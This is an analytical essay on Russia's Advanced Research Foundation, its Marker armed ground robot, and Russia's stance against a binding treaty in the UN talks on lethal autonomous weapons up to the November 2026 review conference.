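# Russia's Advanced Research Foundation and Russia's position in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

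## The Advanced Research Foundation and the Geneva talks

Russia's Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from the Russian Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy) is a state body that funds high-risk defence research. Its fields include robotics, and since 2018 it has been developing Marker, an experimental armed ground robot. Since 2014, Russia has taken part in United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that pick and attack targets without a human operator. Russia opposes any binding ban and argues that existing law is enough.

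Russian diplomats may well have taken this position to protect what Russian engineers want to build. But the foundation and the delegation belong to different parts of the Russian state, and their existence alone doesn't show that one influences the other.

### The foundation

The idea for the foundation came from Dmitry Medvedev, who raised it in 2010 as president. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2013), Medvedev had noted that Russia lacked an effective state apparatus for defence research like DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the bill on 28 September 2012, the upper house approved it on 10 October, and Vladimir Putin signed it on 16 October. RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012) likened the new body to DARPA in its headline and called it the "Future Research Fund". OpenSanctions'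 *Advanced Research Foundation*, a database entry on the organisation, also lists "Foundation for Advanced Research" and "Russian Foundation for Advanced Research Projects", so one body can look like several in English-language reporting.

Under the 2012 law, FPI supports research for defence and state security that could produce qualitatively new results but is far from certain to do so. *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), Siberian Federal University's notice of the law's passage, lists FPI's main functions. Its staff are to form a scientific view of possible threats to the country and ways to remove them, and to decide which lines of risky research deserve support. They then look for ideas, commission their development and test them. Their work ends once theory or experiment has shown that practical use is feasible and worthwhile.

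Other organisations largely take over after a project ends. Undated slides from the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) describe passing on demonstrations, mock-ups, models and software to the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, state corporations and other customers. The scheme also includes arms manufacturers, and whole research teams can move along with the results. FPI therefore does not equip the armed forces, as the Defence Ministry does, or produce weapons in series, as an arms company does. This matters for any comparison with Russian diplomacy, because a robot on an FPI test range shows that part of the state wanted to find out what was possible, but not that the army has ordered the machine or decided how to use it.

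FPI's leaders owe their posts to the president. He appoints a board of 15 trustees, who name the managing directors and propose a candidate for general director, TASS reported in January 2013. Putin had by then chosen 14 trustees, with Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry, as chairman. FPI was planned as a non-profit organisation with up to 100 staff in its first years. The state armaments programme would provide all its funding, and the state would keep the rights to the results. Retired Lieutenant General Andrei Grigoryev became FPI's first head within days. Rogozin had wanted a "fireball" with a sense for the newest things, and observers quoted in The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013) called Grigoryev "a ball of fire and a complete unknown".

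FPI has a similar purpose to DARPA but is supervised differently. DARPA is part of the US Defense Department, whereas FPI, under the plan that TASS described, answers to the Russian government as a whole. Rogozin's reason was that the research should also serve the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Building DARPA-like Agency* placed the new body under the Defence Ministry and said it was expected to oversee some 150 research efforts. But the magazine was relaying a news report from the day after the signing, and Rogozin, who later chaired the board, was in a better position to know. Still, FPI's budget comes entirely from the armaments programme, so it has little reason to stray far from what the security services and the military might want.

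Tsymbal (2013), in *What Russia’s Economy Should Expect from the Adoption of the Federal Law*, reports that some officials promoted FPI as a way to make the defence industry the main driver of innovation for the whole economy, and that sceptics thought this hope groundless.

In 2015, FPI opened a National Center for the Development of Technology and Basic Elements of Robotics. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas 2021), a study for the US Army, cites an October 2015 interview with FPI managers Oleg Martyanov and Igor Denisov, the deputy general director. They said the ideal robot would be a totally autonomous system that thinks and solves tasks like a person, but that it was hard to point to military systems of that kind and that existing robots worked under human control. Some years later, in a remark about Marker reproduced by the trade site Army Recognition, FPI described combat robots as evolving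 towards more autonomous work "with a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". These remarks show that FPI expected the technology to move towards the kind of weapons discussed in Geneva, though neither amounts to a plan for a weapon with no operator.

FPI still seems to be operating. In September 2026 the site spbtech.ru listed it as a support institution, with a Moscow address and a mandate close to the 2012 wording. This is weak evidence, since directory entries often go out of date unnoticed.

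### The talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it a "framework convention". The main treaty contains general provisions, and five protocols cover particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States that want a new protocol must agree to negotiate one and then agree on its text, after which each government decides whether to accept it. Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons have not begun because Russia refused to allow the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 review conference.

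International humanitarian law (IHL) is the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict. For example, it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties, unlike a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

An Article 36 review is a state's own check that a new weapon is lawful, required by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Many states in the talks regard these reviews as a good safeguard. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, also records two doubts about them. Austria pointed out that each government conducts its reviews at its own discretion, so they do not amount to an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous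 Weapons, a group of scientists, added that functions based on machine learning can be difficult to review.

The term LAWS has no agreed definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross applies it to any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, including some already in service. Russia would limit it to unmanned systems that work without any participation by an operator. Both definitions appear in PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Moscow think tank that largely sympathises with the Russian position. The chapter argues that the choice between them is political as well as technical, which is hard to dispute, since the definition determines which weapons a future rule would cover.

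Governments first held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and April 2016, which PIR Center notes had no mandate to reach any particular outcome. Participants in the last meeting recommended a formal body, and the CCW's review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that December. The GGE has met since 2017 and is open to all CCW parties, as well as observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. Its first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that states deliberately kept the mandate broad because, after three years of discussion, they still held very different views of what the problem was.

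The group's main agreed text is a list of eleven guiding principles. States agreed on ten of them in 2018, but only as "possible" principles. In 2019 the group dropped that qualifier and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW parties adopted the list that November. According to the principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. States developing a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and should consider the risk that hackers or terrorists get hold of it. They should also avoid describing these weapons in human terms. The last two principles are that peaceful uses of the technology should be protected and that the CCW is an appropriate forum.

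The principles do not settle the main dispute, because they create no new legal duties and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Governments that think existing law is sufficient can cite the principle on IHL, while those that want a treaty can cite the principle on human responsibility and ask how anyone could guarantee it. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some states wanted a binding instrument, either as a CCW protocol or as a separate treaty, and a few of the proposals included an interim moratorium. Others preferred a political declaration, better weapons reviews or a compilation of existing law with good practices. Some held that no further legal measures were necessary.

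The GGE's latest mandate, which ran until the review conference of November 2026, left that choice open. Delegates were to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so they could draft parts of a possible treaty without agreeing to one. In September 2026 the French delegate reminded the others that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Russian delegate committed Moscow to very little by welcoming the draft under discussion as "another step in the right direction".

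Much of the difficulty comes from the consensus rule. CCW parties decide only when no state objects, so each of the 128 holds a veto. In 2019, for example, the US delegation insisted on removing the phrase "human control" from the final report, arguing that "control" could mean different and even contradictory things. Most states used the phrase, and earlier GGE reports had contained it. But there would have been no report without American agreement, so the GGE removed the stand-alone phrase despite criticism from Brazil and others.

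Disputed text is often removed before any delegation blocks it. At the September 2026 session, the chair deleted a whole paragraph from the draft because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded to them like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but continued working from the shorter text.

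The consensus rule makes Russian policy harder to explain. A government that wants no treaty can block one by withholding its agreement, without persuading anyone. The legal arguments that Russian diplomats make may be their real reasons or a cover for others, and the outcome would be the same either way.

### What would connect them

The best evidence that FPI's projects explain Russia's position in the Geneva talks would be a direct link between them, such as a Russian working paper that defends one of the projects, an FPI official on the delegation, or an instruction from Moscow that names the weapons Russia would lose under a treaty. A public statement to that effect by a senior official would be nearly as strong. Timing would be weaker evidence, though a change in Russia's position soon after a change in the robotics programme would be suggestive. Consistency between Russia's position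 and FPI's projects, such as a definition of LAWS that excludes Russia's robots, is weak evidence on its own, because a government that simply distrusts new arms control treaties could choose the same definition.

According to PIR Center, Russia has argued since the talks began that they should cover only fully autonomous systems. If so, Russia took this position about four years before Marker existed and cannot have adopted it to protect Marker, though it might have done so to protect robots that officials hoped to have one day.

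Siberian Federal University's summary of the law lists no diplomatic function for FPI. The lines of authority over the foundation and the Foreign Ministry meet only at the top, in the government and the presidency. Officials there who wanted to keep military robotics free of new restrictions could be behind both the research money and the objections in Geneva, even if the foundation and the delegation never influenced each other.

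## What Russia has argued and done in the talks

Russian diplomats have argued at the UN since at least 2018 that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature and, because existing law is enough, unnecessary. They are open about the military interests at stake. Russia's 2018 paper, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, praises the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defense interests". Its 2025 submission on military AI lists Russia among the "major developers of AI-enabled weapons systems". But neither paper mentions FPI, Marker or any other Russian weapons project, nor do those of 2019, 2021, 2024 and June 2026.

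### The case against a treaty

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already covers every weapon, however automated. In *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), it saw no need to modernise or adapt that law. Russia also holds that people remain responsible for what a weapon does. In 2018 it placed that responsibility on the officer who orders the weapon's use. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it added that developers and producers are responsible for their decisions too.

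The 2019 guiding principles affirm that IHL applies, so the dispute is over how much it requires. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a split over this in the GGE's 2025 sessions. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross held that existing law implicitly requires human control and judgement, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance, not a legal requirement. Russia wrote in its June 2026 paper that states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law works in practice before they can fulfil their obligations. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is sufficient, though non-binding guidance might provide that understanding just as well as a treaty.

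Russia relies on reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. Its 2019 paper describes a nationwide system that checks prototypes at every stage of development and again once they are in use. Russia opposes a common mandatory procedure for such reviews and would rather see more states join the protocol and withdraw their reservations to it. In its 2024 submission on LAWS, Russia accepted a voluntary exchange of good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets, but pointed out that Article 36 obliges no state to publish its results. That reading is correct, but it leaves other governments with only Russia's assurance that the reviews work.

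Russia also argues that autonomy could make war less dangerous for civilians, because machines can aim more accurately than people and do not get tired or stressed. The 2018 paper gives the example of guided bombs, which hit the same target with less risk to people nearby. But a person chooses a guided bomb's target, so its accuracy is not evidence that a machine can choose targets well. None of the six papers gives error rates or test results for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

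The 2019 paper lists the operator's "ethical, religious or moral stance" among the human failings that LAWS could remove, and Russia has repeated the point in similar words ever since. Moral or religious conviction could lead a soldier to break the law, but it could also lead a soldier to refuse an order to fire on civilians, and a machine would remove that check.

Russia wrote in 2021 that people must keep control over LAWS, however advanced the systems become. But it rejects a common standard for that control and says each state should choose its own forms and methods. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could work out criteria for how "significant" control must be. By 2021 it was calling "meaningful human control" a concept that had no general relevance to law and risked politicising the talks.

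The choice is wide. The 2024 submission lists eight means of control:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing in real operating conditions
- restricting operation to trained people
- control over production
- control over disposal

Most of these measures apply before anyone launches the weapon or after its service life ends. A state could adopt several of them and describe a weapon as under human control even though nobody was watching it. Russia says the weapon's control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to change the weapon's mode of operation or switch it off, but it does not require a person in the upper-level system. The 2024 submission also recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can abort the mission.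 This would be a serious safeguard, but the submission lists it only among measures that "could be effective".

Russia's last argument is that it is too early to discuss restrictions. In 2018 it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because no LAWS existed and states could not agree what the term meant. Eight years later it still held that states should agree on basic terms first. It is reasonable to want a definition before a ban, but under the consensus rule any state, including Russia, can delay a treaty indefinitely by withholding agreement on the definition.

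### How the argument has changed

Russia's conclusion has stayed the same, but it now rejects more terms. In 2021 Russia wrote that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could increase its "predictability" and so promote compliance with IHL. In 2024 it still objected only to "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement". In 2025 it added "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", and dismissed all of these terms as having no general relation to law.

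Yet the same submission lists "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among the means of human control. Russia repeated both positions in June 2026, calling reliability a subjective and non-legal category and also citing it as an advantage of military AI.

Russia can consistently answer that it wants reliable weapons as a matter of engineering and objects only to reliability as an international legal standard, since governments want many things from their equipment that they would not put in a treaty. But Russia also calls human control an important constraint on these weapons. If reliability is one way of providing that control, other states cannot tell whether the constraint holds without some shared standard of reliability.

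The timing of the change suggests that Russia was responding to the drafts under discussion. According to Bruun and colleagues, the GGE chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and the phrase gained support during 2025. Russia may also have raised new objections partly because its 2025 submission was about military AI in general, where terms such as "explainability" are more common, whereas its 2024 submission was about LAWS.

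### The objection from Ukraine

In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, April 2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, compared Russia's claims with its conduct in Ukraine. His main example is a small drone that the operator steers through an onboard camera and a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. This is the "timely intervention and deactivation" that Russia recommends in Geneva. Mako writes that Russian forces have nevertheless deliberately attacked civilians with such drones, a practice known as a "human safari".

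By Mako's figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. He concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-assisted weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with IHL than to strengthen it.

The figures only partly support that conclusion. They do not separate the two armies' drones or adjust for the larger number of drones flying in 2025. More importantly, people steered the drones in Mako's main example and chose whom to hit, so the attacks are little help in judging whether a machine choosing its own targets would make more or fewer mistakes.

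They do count against Russia's claim that human control and existing law are enough. IHL already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the operators had close control over their weapons. Russia answers every concern about LAWS by saying that states should apply existing law in good faith, but on Mako's account its own forces have not done so. The example is also awkward for supporters of a treaty. Mako thinks standards of meaningful human control would help, but an operator who watches the victim on a live video feed would probably meet any such standard.

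### Russia's record up to 2025

Russia already wanted the talks confined to fully autonomous systems, but it had little to block in the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016. Campaigners began to accuse it of obstruction after the GGE started work. The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018), a republished press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, named Russia and the United States among the states that had hampered that November's annual CCW meeting. Governments at the meeting agreed to continue the talks in 2019, with less time and no clear objective.

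Russia stated its opposition most bluntly in September 2021, when it rejected both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing or using LAWS, and called it premature even to discuss negotiating "rules of conduct". Less than three months later, the CCW's review conference ended without agreement on a ban. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists Russia among the states opposed, together with the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, so a ban might have failed even without Russia's opposition.

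The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority. It adopted a resolution on LAWS every year from 2023 to 2025, and Russia voted against all three. Russia explained its reasons in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), accusing the sponsors of trying to open parallel talks in New York that would undermine the GGE. It also objected to deadlines and to the text's emphasis on the dangers of LAWS, and voted separately against ten of the resolution's paragraphs.

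In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States joined Russia in voting against. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. The Assembly also passed a resolution on military AI that month, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and Russia and the United States again voted against. The US delegation objected that the text might lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

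Russia wants talks on LAWS to stay in the CCW and would accept talks on other military uses of AI in the UN Disarmament Commission. Its stated fear of duplicated work may be genuine, but both forums also work by consensus, whereas Russia can be outvoted in the General Assembly and has been since 2023.

Russia does not oppose all new treaties. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the Assembly's disarmament committee that there were no convincing grounds for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, but earlier in the speech supported talks on information security that could lead to legally binding agreements. A general dislike of new international law therefore cannot fully explain Russia's stance on LAWS. But the information security talks, like those on LAWS, will proceed by consensus, so Russia could block any agreement it disliked.

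### The September 2026 text

The GGE's last session before the 2026 review conference was due to end on Friday 4 September. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted there would be any agreement. The group did agree on a text, as Arab News (2026) reported on Saturday in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

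Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had secured the removal of three safeguards from the text. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency summary of the Post's report, describes nearly 15 hours of closed-door revisions on the final day, after officials had switched off the UN cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The safeguards would have required autonomous weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to take ethical considerations into account, and humans to review any target identified by AI before an attack.

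The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. Tan Jingjing (2026) reports in Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the pace of the changes.

The Post relied on three people familiar with the discussions and on documents it had seen. The Russian Foreign Ministry and the US State Department did not respond to its questions. Neither summary specifies which delegation wanted which deletion, and the United States may have had its own reasons for wanting some of them. Tan notes that the Pentagon was rewriting its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which had several provisions resembling the deleted passages.

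Still, Russia's published papers make it easy to believe that it had a part in the deletions. In 2025 it had rejected "predictability" and "reliability" as legal concepts. In June 2026 it had called it counterproductive to bring ethical considerations into the discussion of military AI. It had not specifically opposed human review of AI-selected targets, but compulsory review would have conflicted with its view that each state should choose its own form of control.

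### The November 2026 review conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with only five days to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on the first day. The dispute was over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations before the meeting. Løvold, who gives the most detailed account of the bargaining, reports that a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states were willing to try to finish in one year. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law in this field, so he is not neutral about the result.

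By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which usually mean that delegations disagree. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", or "protocol" with "instrument". On Friday, as the talks ran over time, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that Russia was among the countries "dragging their feet" and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

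The Russian head of delegation reportedly told other delegates that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a tactic, since a diplomat who appears bound by instructions from home can hold out for more concessions. The report attributes the decision to Moscow but does not identify which ministry made it or which weapons, if any, it was meant to protect.

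Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". A treaty was no longer guaranteed, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text no longer contained either.

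States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their target is 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favourably. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the text leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

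Russia gave up less than the new wording might suggest, because it had already asked in June for the expert talks to continue after 2026, and the previous mandate already covered "elements of an instrument". Its position has still moved somewhat. In 2021 it considered even talks on rules of conduct premature, and it has now agreed to help draft an instrument of some kind. But it can still refuse to let that instrument be binding, or to adopt it at all.

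## What the foundation has built, set against Russia's definition

Russia's definition of LAWS is narrow, and Marker is a good test case for it because FPI built the robot to explore autonomy and has described it in some detail. But nearly all the detail comes from FPI, its partner company Android Technics or news agencies quoting them. Independent analysts have had little more than the same announcements and videos to work with.

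### An armed testbed

FPI and Android Technics began work on Marker in March 2018 and built five vehicles, two on tracks and three on wheels, according to the trade site Army Technology. Each weighs about three tonnes. The first appeared on video in February 2019. Rovery, in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, described a turret with a Kalashnikov machine gun, two anti-tank missiles and several sensors. (A UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle.)

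Marker's weapons are interchangeable. In an interview carried by dfnc.ru's *Combat Robot "Marker" to be Completed in 2021* (2020), FPI's deputy head Vitaly Davydov listed machine guns, grenade launchers, drones and loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle until they have a target and then crash into it. He said that putting the robot into service was not FPI's decision. Popular Science's *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* says that Marker was never meant to fight, although later machines based on it would be.

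### Driving alone

Marker's control system receives a route before a long drive. Neural networks, which are programs trained on examples, then process the sensor data and steer the vehicle around obstacles. In 2021, FPI's press office said Marker had covered 30 km of snowy forest and steppe this way, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Marker UGV autonomously runs 30 km over rugged terrain*. Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts* (2021) relayed FPI's later report of a fully autonomous 100 km drive that summer. Army Technology reported that four Markers followed a set route together in the Chelyabinsk region that December as part of their acceptance tests. The project ended in January 2022.

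No independent observer has confirmed these distances. FPI's announcement of the 30 km drive omits the speed, the number of attempts and whether anyone had to intervene. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, said in Popular Science's *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* (2023) that even the late-2021 forest drive took place in "a rather controlled environment".

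FPI wanted Marker to drive itself so that it could work beyond its operator's control range, which is relevant to the Geneva talks even though they are not about driving. Oleg Martyanov, the head of FPI's robotics centre, told reporters in June 2020 that an operator could control Marker from no more than two to five kilometres away. The goal was for the robot to carry out tasks alone, as far away as it could travel, and to launch a reconnaissance drone to update its route and the location of its targets. Defence Blog (2020), which reported these remarks, gave the robot's range as up to 500 km.

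### Aiming and firing

Marker's control system contains a catalogue of visible-light and infrared target images that helps it identify enemy equipment. Separate motors turn the sighting unit and the weapons on either side of it. Alexey Bogdanov, who heads the project's laboratory, said this lets the robot engage several targets at once with different weapons, according to the Russian site www1.ru's *Footage Emerges of Tests of the Long-Awaited "Marker" Combat Robot with "Cornet"* (2025).

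Army Technology reports that Marker tracked targets autonomously and hit them in firing tests in August 2019. In 2023, Evgeny Dudorov, the head of Marker's manufacturer, Android Technics, claimed that it had beaten a human shooter for both speed and accuracy in an exercise designed for a motorised rifle squad (www1.ru, 2023). Even if his claim is true, such an exercise tests speed and accuracy, not whether the software can tell a soldier from a civilian.

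In FPI's 2019 video, a soldier chooses the target by aiming a rifle, and the Marker robot's turret follows the rifle's sight. According to iHLS's *Will Infantrymen Become Spotters for Robots?*, FPI said that an operator could also control Marker remotely. Army Recognition concluded that the robot would fire only after the soldier had validated the target, but could act autonomously "if programmed to do so". The remark about autonomy seems to be the trade site's own judgement. It is plausible, since the software can already recognise and track targets, but it is not a report from FPI that anyone has tried this.

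Bendett told C4ISRNET (2019) that humans were "definitely in the loop" with Marker, meaning that a person decides on each shot. He thought its growing autonomy could move them "on the loop", where the machine fires without approval and a person can only stop it. Thomas cites two Russian military writers, Dul'nev and Korablin, who also wrote in 2019 that a human working by remote control still decided whether to open fire with combat robots.

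### Drones and guard duty

The 2019 video also shows three groups of five quadcopters. They may be helping Marker find targets, but iHLS points out that the editing could just make it look that way. Rovery's *Russia reveals its updated Marker UGV* describes a larger version with a module that launches small reconnaissance drones. Attack drones have remained mostly a plan. According to www1.ru, Dudorov said in April 2023 that Marker could "potentially" carry up to 100 of them.

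In October 2021 a wheeled Marker went to Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, for trials at the Vostochny spaceport. Android Technics told the state agency TASS that the robot had patrolled the perimeter autonomously for ten days, identified buildings and worked with the guards. But it could not yet tell staff from intruders. In remarks carried by Army Recognition, the company said it would first have to enter every employee in a database. Recognising a fixed list of people at a closed site is far easier than separating fighters from civilians in a war, so the trial is evidence of little beyond autonomous patrolling. dfnc.ru's *Marker Robotic Platform to Combat UAVs* lists jamming, nets and suicide drones as options for dealing with intruding drones.

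### Four robots in the Donbas

Dmitry Rogozin, the first chairman of FPI's trustees, took Marker to war. He had also headed Roscosmos during the Vostochny trial. By 2023 he had no government post and led a volunteer group, the Tsar's Wolves. On 2 February he announced on Telegram that four Markers had reached the occupied Donbas, where specialists would load target images, test algorithms for fighting as a group and fit anti-tank weapons. TASS's *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief* repeated the announcement. According to Army Recognition, Rogozin had already claimed that Marker could find and hit American and German tanks "automatically" once it had the right images.

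Rogozin's video showed two robots coming off trucks. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Bendett (2023) could not tell whether operators would steer the robots, approve their targets or only supervise them. He told Popular Science that remote control was likely, to avoid losses, and that there was "a significant PR element". Only five Markers existed (Hauptman, 2023, *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine*), so Rogozin was risking most of the fleet.

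Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, found no later reports in state media or on the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised the robots' arrival. He wrote that any tests were fairly secret and probably took place in a controlled setting. There is no public evidence that a Marker chose a target or fired at anyone in Ukraine.

*Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси* (2026), a survey of Russian ground robots by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, reports that Rogozin wrote in December 2024 that the military customer had lost interest in Marker at the demonstration stage. Rogozin may have wanted to blame the military for the project's failure, but he had promoted Marker harder than anyone and had no obvious reason to invent the rejection. Yet a month later, footage appeared online of a Marker with Kornet anti-tank missiles. StateWatch still classed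 the robot as experimental in April 2026, but noted plans for series production of the Kornet version. Work on Marker evidently continued, but plans for production don't mean the army has ordered it.

FPI has also funded much simpler machines. StateWatch reports that in late 2024 it agreed to fund projects from the Kulibin Club, an inventors' network run by the pro-government People's Front. Companies could receive up to 100 million roubles and had one to six months to deliver. The arrangement funded two tracked robots, the Kur'yer and the Omich. The Kur'yer was already in combat by then, so FPI can claim little credit for inventing it. It is now the most common Russian ground robot at the front, and Bendett put the price of the basic platform at about $11,000. Both robots are remotely controlled, as are current Russian ground robots in general, according to StateWatch. It considers the control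 link their most serious weakness because electronic warfare can easily jam ordinary radio channels.

FPI's older robots also stayed well short of full autonomy. It funded Nerekhta, a one-tonne tracked vehicle in development since 2013, with versions for combat, artillery reconnaissance and transport. Nerekhta provided reconnaissance and fire support in the Zapad-2021 exercise, which Bendett calls a scripted drill. StateWatch found no record of its use in combat against Ukraine. FPI also had Android Technics build FEDOR, a humanoid robot, between 2014 and 2016, partly to test remote control. According to Rovery, FEDOR learned to drive a car and operate guns with both hands. It later went to the International Space Station.

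### Two weapons and two definitions

Russia's 2018 paper to the GGE quotes the Defence Ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system as an unmanned piece of equipment, "not a munition", that performs military and support tasks by remote control, autonomously or through a mixture of the two. Its 2019 paper proposed a definition that would limit the talks to "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

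The wording is so similar that the diplomats probably started from the ministry's definition and removed remote and mixed control. This did not reverse Russia's position, because Russia had cited the ministry's definition only as an example of national usage and had already argued in the same 2018 paper that existing highly automated weapons should not count as LAWS.

The table applies both definitions to Marker and to a loitering munition. Marker appears three times because its status depends on what the operator does.

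| Weapon | Defence Ministry definition, quoted in 2018 | Russia's definition of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, operator approves each shot | Covered | Not covered |
| Marker chooses targets, operator can stop it | Covered | Unclear: is supervision "involvement"? |
| Marker chooses targets and fires alone | Covered | Covered, if preparing the mission is not "involvement" |
| Loitering munition | Not covered | Not covered |

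In FPI's videos, a soldier picks the Marker's target, so the Marker shown there is not a LAWS under the 2019 definition. Russia would call it a highly automated system. The definition also excludes the Kur'yer and Omich, which are remotely controlled, and everything else FPI is known to have put in the field. It would cover the kind of system FPI said it was working towards, such as a Marker that fights alone hundreds of kilometres away, as Martyanov hoped.

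Even that depends on how strictly we read "any involvement". People choose Marker's destination and load its target images, and Russia wrote in 2018 that an autonomous system "cannot perform its functions without a human behind it". If preparation counted as involvement, no weapon would meet the definition and the GGE would have nothing to discuss, so Russia presumably means involvement during the mission.

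Russia's definition produces an odder result for loitering munitions. Russia already has two, the Kub and the Lancet, which Chatham House lists alongside other unmanned aircraft. A version that searched for people and attacked them with no operator would do what supporters of a ban fear, but it would not be a LAWS, because it is a munition. The 2018 text leaves some room for argument. It excludes unguided munitions, munitions under human control, mines and unexploded ordnance from the ministry's definitions, and a munition that finds its own target is none of these. But the phrase "not a munition" supports excluding it, and in both papers Russia opposed discussing drones as LAWS at all.

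Davydov's plan to arm Marker with loitering munitions would combine the two cases. Under Russia's definition, a Marker that launched one without an operator would be a LAWS, but the munition that did the killing would not.

### The operator's shrinking role

Russia's definition rules out any involvement of the operator, but Russia also demands that an operator or an "upper-level control system" be able to intervene. The two are compatible if the power to intervene is like the emergency brake on a driverless train, which is always available but isn't used on a normal journey. An operator who used it would become involved, but the weapon would still have been designed to work without one.

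In practice, an operator can stop a weapon only while in contact with it. FPI wanted Marker to act alone largely because contact failed after a few kilometres. Relays or satellites could extend the range, but an enemy might jam them. Without contact, only a system on board or nearby could intervene, which Russia's wording allows.

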